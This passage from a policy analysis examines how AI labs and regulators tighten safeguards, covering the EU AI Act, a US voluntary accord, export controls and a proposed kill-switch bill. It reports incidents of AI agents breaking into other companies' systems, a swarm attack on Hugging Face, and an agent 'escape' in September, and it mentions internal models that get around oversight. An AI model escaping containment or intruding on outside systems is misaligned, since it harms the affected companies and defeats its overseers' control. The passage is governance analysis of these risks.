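No lab or government tightened safeguards because a sector-wide indicator had crossed a threshold. An incident played a part in three episodes, and a finding about a single model played a part in four. Only the embedded evaluators came close to being a response to a sector-wide indicator. Amodei justified them partly by arguing that AI had been advancing much faster across the industry since about the summer. But he named no figure that had to rise before the evaluators came in or fall before they could leave. In August, OpenAI also mentioned rapid progress, but in its own research.

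Incidents prompt a lab to tighten safeguards only after something has gone wrong, which is tolerable when the first accident is small. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Tests of a model's ability give earlier warning, and they led Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners from the start. But each test covers only one model at one lab. After July, a sector-wide rule could have made every lab check its isolation at once, whereas Anthropic was still saying in August that it did not need to slow down.

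An indicator might not have done better, because the pretraining figures that look like a warning in hindsight were not public before July. Six episodes at three companies within about seven months are also too few to show how labs would behave in a longer or more expensive slowdown.

Public accounts may also make labs look more responsive than they are, because a lab is more likely to announce that it tightened its safeguards than that it saw a warning and carried on. Most of what is known about why each pause began and ended comes from the companies. Some reported steps are difficult to confirm. For example, 北京商报 reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement.

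### Who could tighten safeguards across the sector

No law or agreement in the European Union or the United States makes requirements for every lab rise and fall with an indicator. Labs could try to arrange this among themselves, but competition law makes that difficult. For this reason, Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. According to TechSpot, his call for a slowdown and support for it from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

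The European Commission has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

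The Commission applies these powers to particular companies and models. It needs evidence of a breach or of a serious risk, so it cannot order every lab to strengthen isolation merely because progress has sped up. The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold as technology advances, after giving the European Parliament and the member states at least three months to object. But a new threshold would only change which models the duties apply to. The leading models are already covered, so changing it would not strengthen their safeguards.

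It is also unclear how far the Act applies inside a lab. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both of OpenAI's pauses concerned such work. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover these tests. A counterargument is that the exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's systems is plainly acting outside the lab, but lawmakers probably wrote the exception with planned trials in mind, not escapes.

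OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with EU and Californian law, falls in between. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a European buffer built on the current Act would miss the internal models that Mehta's design would cover first.

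The US administration has said that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The result is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a voluntary agreement with six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It asks them for four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Amodei adds that the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

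These duties are constant, with no provision for tightening them during a surge. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. That would make audits compulsory, but an indicator and a rule for responding to it would still have to be added. The political will to use such a rule may also be missing. According to Condon, President Trump said days before the signing that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, although he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

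The US government has already used export controls to force a lab to act. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive an escalation in the use of such controls. Anthropic announced the suspension the day it received the directive, while banks get up to a year's notice of a higher buffer. In principle, the government could send similar orders to every leading lab. But the June order restricted who could use a model and did not change how the lab tested or isolated it. The law firm also expects AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Once they can do that, a similar order would leave most American users with access, so it would restrict use much less than the first one did.

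Some members of Congress want a more direct power and were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A power to shut systems down would suit an emergency such as the September escape. A buffer needs finer control, because an authority that can only shut systems down or do nothing will tend to wait until the danger is obvious.
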